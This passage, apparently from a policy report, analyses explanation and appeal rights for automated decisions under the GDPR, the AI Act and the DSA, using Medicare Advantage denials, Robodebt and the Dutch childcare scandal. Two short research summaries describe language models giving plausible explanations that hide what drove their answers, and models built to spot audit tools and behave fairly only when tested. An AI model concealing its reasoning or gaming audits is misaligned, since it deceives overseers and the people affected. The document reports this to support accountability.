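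This prevents a company from deciding alone what it can keep secret, but a judge who reads that the cleaner earns €1,200 a month has no reason to doubt the figure, while the cleaner would recognise the mistake immediately. The agency should therefore separate the information it holds about her from how the model uses it. It might have a case for keeping the weight of 0.03 secret, but it is hard to see how her own recorded income could be a trade secret.

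The GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic applies to decisions it treats as solely automated. Since the SCHUFA ruling, these can include producing a credit score. If a caseworker had meaningfully reviewed the cleaner's refusal, the cleaner might not have this right. She could still use the GDPR's general right of access to ask for a copy of her personal data, which in her case would be enough to find the error.

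### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets someone affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when a human took a meaningful part in the decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the text after the changes of July 2026.

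Annex III includes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, assess creditworthiness or filter job applications. Article 86 excludes one category on the list, safety systems for critical infrastructure, and EU or national law may make further exceptions. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It is therefore likely to be used mainly when an officer considered the system's output before deciding, because the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic may not apply in those cases.

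It is less clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not postpone Article 86. But for the systems in Annex III, the amendments postponed the rules for classifying them as high-risk, and the duties that follow, until 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same month for those duties.

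The text supports two readings. On the first, an applicant for benefits may already have the right, because benefits systems are on the Annex III list. On the second, nobody has the right yet, because no Annex III system is legally "high-risk" until the postponed rules apply. The first reading fits the article on dates better, since lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too but did not. But the postponed rules also exempt some of the listed systems, so until they apply, nobody can be sure which systems Article 86 covers. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, an organisation would be prudent to answer requests.

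The delay also postpones the duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them. On the first reading, the cleaner can already ask for an explanation of the system's role, but until December 2027 the AI Act does not require the agency to tell her that it used one. The GDPR requires notice of solely automated decisions, and some US states also have notice requirements.

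### The Dutch draft on explanations

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act says in detail what a good explanation contains. AP published draft guidance on this for solely automated decisions under the GDPR on 21 April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. It planned to publish the guidance later in the year, according to CPDP's workshop announcement *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

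According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft distinguishes general explanations from specific ones. An organisation should always give a general explanation, usually before the decision, of the categories of data it may use and the overall weight of each factor. On request, it should also give a specific explanation of the data used in the person's case, the weight of each factor in that case, any intermediate scores, and how the data relate to the outcome.

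People who have to request their data may not receive them in time to appeal. PPC Land reports that an organisation has a month to answer a request and can take up to two more in complex cases. If the benefits agency allows 30 days to appeal, the cleaner could request her data on the day the refusal arrives and still receive them too late. The agency can prevent this by putting the most important data in the refusal letter. AP recommends a similar layout, in which a first layer gives the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the most relevant data, and a second gives more detail.

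AP also wants plain wording. It cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. In one of AP's examples of bad wording, a lender tells a loan applicant that he "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the better version, the lender says that it rejected the application and that the amount requested had the greatest influence. If the system had misread €5,000 as €50,000, the applicant still couldn't tell from this letter unless it also gave the amount the system used.

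The draft allows an organisation to limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, but not to refuse one. The organisation must identify a concrete risk, explain as much as it can, and tell the person that it has left something out and why. It must also tell them that they can complain to the AP and go to court.

AP discusses counterfactuals and factor weighting for complex models. Factor weighting estimates how much each input contributed to a result. Suppose the benefits agency's average applicant has a recorded income of €400 and one child, which gives a score of 0.72. Compared with this average, the cleaner loses 0.24 because of her recorded income and 0.04 because she has no children, which brings her to 0.44. These contributions are exact because the formula is simple. Tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate them for complex models by testing how the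 output changes when the inputs change.

PPC Land reports that AP cites an interdisciplinary study of techniques for explaining AI decisions, which found that none yet explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it. AP sees no adequate technique for the most opaque models, so an organisation must work out whether it can explain such a model's decisions before using it.

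### Decisions by language models

If an organisation asks a large language model why it refused someone, AP does not accept the answer as an explanation, because the model cannot examine its own parameters or training. In AP's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. The multiplication shows that the answer is right, but not how the model produced it.

Experiments support AP's caution. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with features that pushed them towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was option A. The models often switched to a wrong answer and produced plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Newer models' explanations may be more reliable,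 but a fluent explanation still doesn't prove what caused the output.

If AP keeps this position, an agency that let a language model read each file and decide alone probably could not adequately explain its refusals to applicants. The agency could instead use the model only to extract the date her job ended from the cleaner's letter, then apply a short set of written rules to decide the claim. Nobody could fully explain how the model read the letter, but the agency could print the date in its decision and the cleaner could correct it.

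### Whether explanations reveal errors

The Finnish borrower's case shows that an explanation can expose a serious fault, but one case is not enough to tell how often this happens. Douglas (2025) argues in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME only approximate a complex model, so their explanations may be wrong or create misplaced trust. He concludes that only models simple enough for people to follow should make fully automated decisions.

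Douglas offers no measurements to support the argument, which applies better to some errors than to others. An approximate explanation may well conceal that a model gives income too much weight. But the cleaner needs to see the income on her record, which the agency can copy exactly from the file.

People may not notice a model's mistakes even when the model is simple. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked laypeople to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Someone reading about her own job knows the facts much better than participants judging other people's flats, but she could also miss a wrong figure on a page full of weights.

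An organisation could also mislead people deliberately. SHAP and LIME test a model on many slightly altered records, and Slack and colleagues showed how to exploit this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built models that discriminated on real records but recognised the altered ones and judged them without bias. The tools then often ranked a harmless factor as the main influence. An applicant who sees only the explanation cannot detect this, so an auditor needs access to the model itself.

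The benefits agency can check its explanations by changing the factor given in a letter and running the case again. If the agency attributes the refusal to the cleaner's recorded income, setting that income to zero should change the result, and here it raises her score to 0.80. If the refusal still stands after the change, the letter has not given her the fact she needs to contest.

An agency could test whether people notice errors by giving volunteers a short description of an invented applicant and a refusal letter with one false fact. Suppose 25 of 100 volunteers find the false fact in a letter that explains the model, while 70 of another 100 find it in a letter that lists the data used. The agency should then send the letter that lists the data.

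## How appeals work and how many errors they correct

Suppose the cleaner's refusal letter shows the wages that the benefits agency recorded, and she has her dismissal letter ready to send. Whether she gets the benefit now depends on how the agency handles appeals. The outcome for the other 599 people the agency wrongly refused depends mostly on whether they appeal.

### The parts of an appeal

An affected person may need a relative, doctor or adviser with the right to appeal on their behalf, for example if they are in hospital or cannot read the decision letter. Some of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed also proposed letting many people bring one case together. This would help people challenge a system's design, such as a threshold that disadvantages one group, because a single applicant rarely has enough information to do so.

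The agency can reasonably set a deadline for appeals because it cannot keep every file open indefinitely, but people need enough time to obtain their data and collect evidence. Any fee will be hardest on applicants whose case is that they have no money.

Only some appeals suspend the decision while they are pending. When an agency stops an existing benefit, suspending that decision continues the payments. Suspending the refusal of the cleaner's claim would not help her, because she has never received the benefit, so she would need an interim payment. If the agency made such payments, some would go to people who later lose their appeals, and the agency would have to recover that money or write it off.

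The agency has to accept new evidence, such as the cleaner's letter, but the reviewer also needs the evidence used in the original decision. Aler Tubella and colleagues recommend recording the inputs to each decision and the relevant circumstances at the time, and keeping the version of the model that made the decision if the model has since changed. With these records, a reviewer can tell whether the agency broke its own rules or applied them correctly to a wrong figure. The cleaner should win the appeal in either case, but what the agency has to fix depends on which error occurred.

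Internal reviewers work for the organisation that made the decision. They can usually act quickly and correct the record themselves, but they may be reluctant to find fault with colleagues. External reviewers, such as tribunals, ombudsmen and courts, are more independent but generally slower and more expensive. Many systems offer internal review first, then external review.

The rules must also set how much weight a reviewer gives the first decision. A reviewer may decide the case afresh, or change the decision only if it was clearly wrong. A reviewer who considers only whether the refusal was reasonable based on the file would uphold the decision to refuse the cleaner, because the tax record did show wages.

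Finally, the reviewer should give the result and the reasons in writing. If the cleaner loses, she needs the reasons to decide whether to appeal again. If she wins, staff can use them to look for other people with the same outdated record.

### The share of errors that appeals correct

A simple formula gives the effect of appeals on wrongful refusals:

Share of wrongful refusals corrected = share appealed × share of those reversed

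Suppose people appeal 10 per cent of the agency's 600 wrongful refusals and 2 per cent of its 2,400 rightful ones. That makes 60 appeals from eligible people and 48 from ineligible people. If reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrongful refusals appealed and 10 per cent of the rightful ones, they reverse 48 wrongful refusals and about 5 rightful ones. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change, is therefore about 49 per cent.

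One refusal in five is wrong, and appeals correct only 48 of these 600 errors, or 8 per cent. The share of appeals that succeed therefore does not prove that the agency's appeals work or that half its refusals are wrong. In the table, the reviewers stay the same and only who appeals changes.

| Share of wrongful refusals appealed | Share of rightful refusals appealed | Appeals | Overturn rate | Wrongful refusals corrected |
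|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 108 | 49% | 48 (8%) |
| 10% | 10% | 300 | 24% | 48 (8%) |
| 50% | 10% | 540 | 49% | 240 (40%) |
| 2% | 0% | 12 | 80% | 10 (2%) |

The first and third rows have the same overturn rate, but appeals correct five times as many errors in the third. The row with the highest overturn rate has the fewest corrections.

An agency can also use the formula to decide what to improve. If reviewers reversed every wrongful refusal they saw, the number of corrections would rise from 48 to 60. If instead the agency got another 10 per cent of the wrongly refused to appeal, the number would rise to 96.

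An agency cannot use its appeal records alone to calculate what share of its errors are corrected, because those records leave out the errors nobody contested. It also needs a random audit. Based on the earlier sample of 400 refusals, an estimated 480 to 720 refusals were wrongful, so 48 corrections would be between 7 and 10 per cent of them.

A second level of appeal corrects few additional errors if people have to ask for it. Of the 60 eligible people who appeal, 12 lose the first time. If a quarter of those 12 appeal again, and the second reviewer also reverses 80 per cent of their refusals, the agency corrects two or three more errors. If the agency automatically sent every upheld refusal to the second reviewer, that reviewer would receive 55 cases and correct about 10 errors.

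### People only on appeal

In *How AI can learn from the law* (2023), Cohen, Babic and colleagues propose that a machine should make the first decision and that people should get involved only when someone appeals. They write mainly about medicine but mean the idea to apply to other fields, such as lending.

They argue in part that appeals take less time than approving every decision. At one hour each, the benefits agency's 108 appeals would take 108 hours, while approving all 10,000 decisions takes nearly 1,700. They also argue that adding a person to every first decision can make decisions worse, as it did when the agency's officers wrongly overrode 5 per cent of correct outputs.

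Another of their reasons is that an affected person may supply a fact the designers never thought to include, which can then improve the system. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a program that ranks patients for kidney transplants partly by their distance from the donor. Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might conclude that a patient there deserves a different result, much as in Meehl's broken-leg case. A further reason is that reviewers can weigh moral questions that designers should not try to automate.

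They add that people most want a say in a decision when they have the most to lose from it. If software ranks a couple's embryos and finds none suitable, a young couple with money can try again, but an older couple may never have another chance and may badly want to put their case to an embryologist.

The proposal suits people like the cleaner, but it does not help the 540 wrongly refused people who do not appeal, and it does not correct the 400 wrongful grants. It is also harder to apply when a successful appeal harms someone else. The benefits agency can pay the cleaner without taking money from another claimant, but a patient who wins a kidney on appeal takes it from another patient, who would presumably want a hearing too.

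Cohen and colleagues borrow several details from American courts. Appeal judges there decide some questions afresh and defer to the trial judge on others, depending on who is better placed to answer them. A reviewer might likewise change a machine's reading of an X-ray only for clear error, but examine afresh whether a model is unfair. In the cleaner's case, the reviewer should decide afresh whether she still earns wages, and can then leave the scoring to the model.

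Cohen and colleagues suggest that a specialised team could hear all appeals about one kind of system, just as one specialised court hears American patent appeals. If many hospitals used the same system, they could send appeals to one central body, though this might raise problems with patient privacy and legal liability.

Reviewers could also consider similar cases together, since some faults show up only across many files, as in an audit. Cohen and colleagues cite a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of their need for care. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them than for equally ill white patients.

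### Discretionary appeals, fees and free help

Cohen and colleagues worry that too many appeals would cancel the savings from automation. They suggest that people might have no automatic right to a review, and that a panel could choose which cases to hear, as the US Supreme Court does.

The comparison with the Supreme Court is poor because people who ask the Court to hear a case have usually had a trial and one appeal already. The cleaner has had neither, so if the panel declined her case, nobody would have considered what she had to say. If being heard is part of being treated as a person, the agency would wrong her even if its refusal were correct.

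A defender of letting the panel decline appeals could argue that it has to read a person's request first, which amounts to a short written hearing. That is fair if the panel reads her evidence and gives a reason, but by then it has done most of the work of deciding the appeal.

Suppose the panel spends ten minutes screening each of the 108 requests and accepts 80 per cent of those from eligible people and 25 per cent of the rest. It then hears 60 cases and corrects 38 errors. The whole process takes 78 hours, compared with 108 for hearing every request. Screening therefore saves the agency 30 hours but leaves about 10 more eligible people without the benefit. Letting a panel choose which cases to hear is easier to defend at a later stage, once everyone who asked has had one full review.

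Cohen and colleagues also mention flat fees, making the losing side pay costs, and penalties for frivolous appeals. In the benefits example, these measures could deter few appeals from ineligible people, who file only 48. If a fee halved appeals from both eligible and ineligible people, the agency would save 54 hours of review but correct 24 fewer errors.

They also suggest free "appeal assistants", modeled on public defenders, in case only well-resourced people appeal. If assistants doubled the share of eligible people who appealed, the agency would correct 48 more errors with 60 more hours of review, plus the assistants' time. For a benefits agency, paying for assistants looks much better than collecting fees.

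### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives social media users two levels of appeal. Under Article 20, they can complain to the platform, for instance about a removed post. Under Article 21, they can go to an independent, certified dispute body, which must charge nothing or only a nominal fee (Hughes, 2026, *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*).

People who report illegal content can also appeal if the platform rejects their report, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Leaving a harmful post up is like wrongly granting a benefit, so these appeals can correct a kind of error that appeals at the benefits agency cannot.

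*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures on the first level of appeal, to the platforms themselves. Over two years, users contested 165 million decisions, and the platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million. The dispute bodies, which are the second level, examined far fewer cases, just over 1,800 in the first half of 2025, according to Agence Europe.

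Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It could accept about half of them, and it made more than 10,200 decisions. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the 2,907 cases where it could examine the content. In the other 7,378 cases, 72 per cent of the total, it decided for the user by default because it did not receive the content from the platform.

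Users won 88 per cent of the time if default decisions count as wins, but a default decision contains no finding about the post or account. Decisions based on the content are rarest for suspended accounts. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but obtained the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150, overturning the platform's decision in 35 per cent of them. Platforms also do not have to follow the centre's decisions, and the centre lacks consistent data on whether they do. A user whose income depends on an account may therefore win and still not get it back.

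*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, also finds that platforms' limited participation and information-sharing make the system less effective. Some of the researchers work for another dispute body, so they have an interest in stronger duties for platforms.

The 30 and 59 per cent rates cover different cases, so they do not show that outside reviewers are twice as willing to correct a mistake. Neither rate separates decisions by software from those by human moderators. Calculating the share of errors that appeals correct would also require an estimate of the wrong decisions that nobody contested.

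### Appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers

The American figures provide more of the numbers the formula needs. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. For many services, the insurer must agree in advance to pay, a step called prior authorisation.

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed.

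Two 2026 reports by the inspector general of the US health department cover care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises the results. The last column of the table is the share appealed multiplied by the share reversed.

| Service | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed |
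|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The overturn rates range from 36 to 95 per cent of appealed denials, but appeals reverse between 9 and 17 per cent of all denials in every row. The share of errors corrected also depends on how many of the other denials were wrong. Suppose every reversed denial in 2024 was an error and every upheld one was correct. If 20 per cent of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong, appeals corrected about a third of all errors. If 80 per cent were wrong, they corrected about an eighth.

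As in *Mathews*, some reversals may reflect new evidence. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor later supplied. Insurers also have a reason to reverse their own denials, because any denial they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the plan's public quality rating falls if the reviewer overturns it.

Newer figures fit that explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no automatic outside review, but the plans also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The 67 per cent figure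 is not evidence of a fall since 2024, because it covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

Even a successful appeal takes time. Denials delayed care after a hospital stay by an average of five to six days, and many patients pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital.

### Where AI entered the denials

None of these totals separates denials that involved AI from the rest. The best documentary evidence is in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, based on internal documents from three large insurers. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was introducing several automated tools.

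One of the tools approved some requests automatically and sent others to staff. In tests, it made reviews faster and increased denials. The company attributed the increase in denials to evidence the original reviewers had missed. Clinicians still issued the denials. The documents show that software influenced decisions, but not how many denials it caused or how many of those were wrong.

The company's subsidiary naviHealth has an algorithm, nH Predict, that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with earlier patients. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide who could enter a nursing facility. HHS OIG's report on nursing facilities, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), found that insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's appealed denials. Those denials concerned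 admissions, so the figure is not an error rate for the algorithm.

nH Predict is also the subject of a lawsuit that patients and families filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used it to cut off rehabilitation that patients still needed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter critical of insurers, they also allege that patients won about 90 per cent of appeals but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If both figures were right, appeals would have reversed fewer than two denials in every thousand. Social media posts have presented the 90 per cent as the algorithm's error rate, but it is an alleged overturn rate among the few who appealed.

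UnitedHealthcare denies the lawsuit's allegations. It says medical directors make its coverage decisions and staff use nH Predict to help plan care, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In February 2025 a judge let two contract claims proceed and held that federal law barred most of the others. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it developed nH Predict. The plaintiffs are now asking to represent a larger group of patients, and no court has decided whether their allegations are true.

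The plaintiffs also allege that the company wore patients down with repeated denials and approved any appeal that reached a late stage, so that nobody ever completed the process. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not completed their appeals, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). If the second allegation is true, each late approval helped one patient but also kept a judge from reviewing the practice.

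AI can also predict who will appeal. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify likely appeals early. They said they wanted to make the correct decision sooner, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that they were concerned about denials likely to be appealed rather than wrongful denials in general.

In the benefits example, if the agency could predict exactly which 60 wrongly refused people would appeal, it could grant only their claims. Reviewers would then see 48 appeals, all from ineligible people, and reverse about 5 refusals. The overturn rate would fall from 49 to 10 per cent, but 540 eligible people would still have no benefit.

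### People who do not appeal

Weak cases are unlikely to explain most failures to appeal. In 2022, patients and providers in traditional Medicare appealed 1.5 per cent of denials for certain medical equipment and won 64 per cent of those appeals, according to KFF. For ambulance transport, they appealed 20 per cent of denials and won 26 per cent of those appeals. The few who appealed about equipment may have had the strongest cases, but many of those who didn't appeal probably had good ones too.

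*Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan, 2018), a book on how people deal with public agencies, divides the obstacles into three kinds. People have to learn that they can appeal and how to do it, gather documents and fill in forms, and bear the stress or stigma. These obstacles are hardest on people who have little money or time or are in poor health. Cohen and colleagues add that poor or otherwise vulnerable patients may find it harder to challenge a decision that seems authoritative.

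Some people have other reasons for not appealing. An applicant may agree with the refusal or have found work, and a patient who has to leave hospital tomorrow may not be able to wait for an answer.

Organised help seems to increase the number of appeals. Appeals Centre Europe had its busiest month in March 2026, which it attributes to strong engagement from user groups. Such help can also make corrections less evenly spread. Suppose half of the benefits agency's 600 wrongly refused applicants have an adviser, and 18 per cent of them appeal, compared with 2 per cent of the other half. Appeals would still correct 48 errors, but 43 of those would be for people with advisers.

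KFF's figures count denials, not people, so they do not show whether poorer or sicker patients appeal less. An agency could find out by calling a random sample of refused applicants who did not appeal, asking them why, and checking their cases.

### Whether a right to appeal makes decisions seem fairer

Cohen and colleagues cite social psychology research suggesting that an option to appeal makes a procedure seem fairer. But in 2023 they found little direct evidence comparing different ways of involving people in automated decisions, and the relevant experiments do not all agree.

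Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, gave students a task with a target set by the experimenter. Students who could give their opinion before the target was set thought the procedure fairest. Those who could give it only afterwards, when they could no longer change the target, still thought the procedure fairer than those who could not give an opinion at all did.

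An experiment on social media found no such benefit. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several forms of appeal against automated content moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none made the decisions seem fairer or more trustworthy, or gave people a greater sense of control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision, to automation itself and to the platform's inconsistency. Reviewing one post would not address the last two objections.

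The kind of review may explain part of the difference. *What's the Appeal?* (2022), a later study by Lyons and other researchers, found that people preferred a quick review by a human that they could take part in, and rated human review with participation as the fairest kind. A form sent to a platform's complaints system with no visible follow-up offers little of this.

Perceived fairness is also a poor test of whether appeals work. The students in the 1990 experiment felt better treated after speaking to someone who had already made the decision, so an agency could probably improve its satisfaction scores with an appeal that never changes a decision.

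## Putting a wrong decision right

Suppose the cleaner wins her appeal three months after the refusal. The agency will pay her from now on, but she has gone three months without the money, she is behind with the rent, and the old wages are still on her tax record. So the agency may have to do much more than reverse the refusal.

### From reversal to repair

Any reviewer with the authority to change the decision can reverse it, but the new decision also needs a start date. If the agency treats the cleaner as eligible only from the day she won, the mistake still stands for the three months before. Reversal can also come too late. An employer that wrongly screened out a candidate has usually filled the post by the time anyone notices.

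The next step is to restore what the person lost because of the decision. If the benefit is worth €800 a month, the agency owes the cleaner €2,400 and perhaps interest. This is easy when the loss is a recorded sum of money, but harder when a platform wrongly closes a trader's account, because reopening it does not bring back customers who went elsewhere.

The wrong data may also have reached other organisations. If the agency shared the cleaner's recorded wages with the housing office, that office may cut her rent support because of the same non-existent income. To correct more than its own files, the agency needs a list of everyone who received the record. Each recipient then has to correct its copy and reconsider any decision based on it.

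Compensation covers the further consequences, such as late fees, loan interest or an illness brought on by the strain. The cleaner has to show what she lost and that the refusal caused it, which is often the hardest part of a claim.

All of this could happen without any change to the system, which might then refuse her again at the next review. The agency also has to repair the data feed, rule or model at fault and look for other people harmed in the same way. To find them, it needs records of past decisions that staff can search by cause. Chatham House, a British policy institute, similarly describes remedy under human rights law as effective reparation, accountability for those responsible, and measures to prevent a recurrence.

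### Many errors with one cause

In the benefits example, appeals corrected 48 of the 600 wrongful refusals. If the same reviewers re-examined all 3,000 refusals, they would correct 480 of the wrongful ones but also reverse 240 of the 2,400 rightful ones. At an hour per case, the work would take 3,000 hours.

The agency can do better if it knows what caused the wrongful refusals. In its audit, it traced about half of them to old tax records. Suppose a search finds 500 refusals in which an old tax record conflicts with the income the applicant declared, and 300 of them are wrongful. The agency could have reviewers re-examine all 500 cases, or simply grant all 500 applications.

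| What the agency does | Hours of review | Wrongful refusals corrected | Rightful refusals reversed | Fall in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for appeals | 108 | 48 | 5 | 43 |
| Re-examines all 3,000 refusals | 3,000 | 480 | 240 | 240 |
| Re-examines the 500 with conflicting records | 500 | 240 | 20 | 220 |
| Grants those 500 without review | Almost none | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Re-examining the 500 reduces total errors almost as much as re-examining everything, in a sixth of the time, but it leaves 360 eligible people without the benefit, compared with 120 after the full re-examination. The agency could start with the 500 and then decide whether re-examining the rest is worth the time. It would also have to ask people for evidence or check with employers, since the reviewers' success rate comes from appeals, where applicants send in the evidence they have.

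Governments sometimes grant relief to a whole group without reviewing each case. *Technology and Public Law* describes how the British Post Office wrongfully prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches, because its Horizon accounting software had reported shortfalls that did not exist. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing convictions without waiting for each person to appeal. Ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people too.

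Chatham House observes that systems based on individual complaints deal better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many. One reason is that most people never complain. Another is that an organisation can lose one case after another without changing what it does.

### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt compared people's reported incomes with their tax records. Those records often covered a longer period than the fortnight used to calculate benefits, so the system spread the income evenly across that period. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second. Averaging would give her A$500 in every fortnight. If she claimed benefits in the second half and correctly reported no income, the system would calculate that she had been overpaid. Unless she could explain the difference, often with evidence from years before, she would owe a debt.

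People made the most important decisions in the Robodebt scheme, though the Royal Commission that investigated it considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, quotes the Commission's account of how the scheme began. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change.

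People who appealed often had a good case. Beach notes that a tribunal rejected averaging as proof of a debt in many decisions, yet the government continued the scheme. Each ruling could cancel one person's debt, but the system kept producing new ones. The government stopped only in November 2019. *Technology and Public Law* reports that in the same month the Federal Court held that the basis for the debts was irrational and therefore unlawful.

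By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records. The correction covered the whole system, and nobody had to prove that their own debt was wrong. By the time of the first class action settlement, the government had refunded A$707.9 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

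That settlement added A$112 million, mainly for the time people had gone without their money. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, it came to at most about A$260 each for some 394,000 people. Another 202,000 class members received nothing because their debts rested on payslips or other evidence they had supplied, but they still lost the right to sue over similar claims. The judge thought the negligence claims were weak and saw little evidence that officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

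The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Relying on these documents, two class members sought in 2024 to reopen the settlement so they could claim misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm. In June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 approval and approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation.

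According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individually assessed losses should begin in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme started. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The government had promised that the budget package that included Robodebt would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

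### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether they qualified. If it found a fault, such as a missing document or a small unpaid contribution from the parents, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Many families faced debts of tens of thousands of euros, and officials wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. A parliamentary inquiry titled its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice").

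This all-or-nothing rule caused most of the financial harm. From 2013, officials used a risk model to help select which applications to check. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with high scores, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why a score was high.

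Appeals failed in the Netherlands for a different reason than in Australia. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's reading of the law, so a parent could prove that her mistake was tiny and still lose. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament gradually exposed the practice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

The Dutch government had already promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. In a letter of February 2026 published by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal), a minister reported that the recovery organisation had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. In answers published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government said that about 60 per cent of recognised victims had received exactly €30,000 and that the average was about €40,400. The total came to more than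 €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 compensated parents. Some were still waiting in 2026 for compensation for additional losses.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan laid off staff at its unemployment agency and introduced MiDAS, a fraud detection system that cost US$46 million. *Technology and Public Law* reports that the system treated any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct and automatically made a default finding against the person. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a 400 per cent penalty and interest. Someone accused of wrongly receiving US$1,000 would owe US$5,000 before interest.

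MiDAS falsely accused tens of thousands of people between 2013 and 2015. The book gives an error rate of 93 per cent, and the 85 per cent mentioned earlier probably comes from a later review of more cases. The agency seized tax refunds and took money from wages, and 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy. The debts damaged people's credit records for seven years, which made it harder to find a job or rent a home. Refunding the penalty would not have removed the debts from those records.

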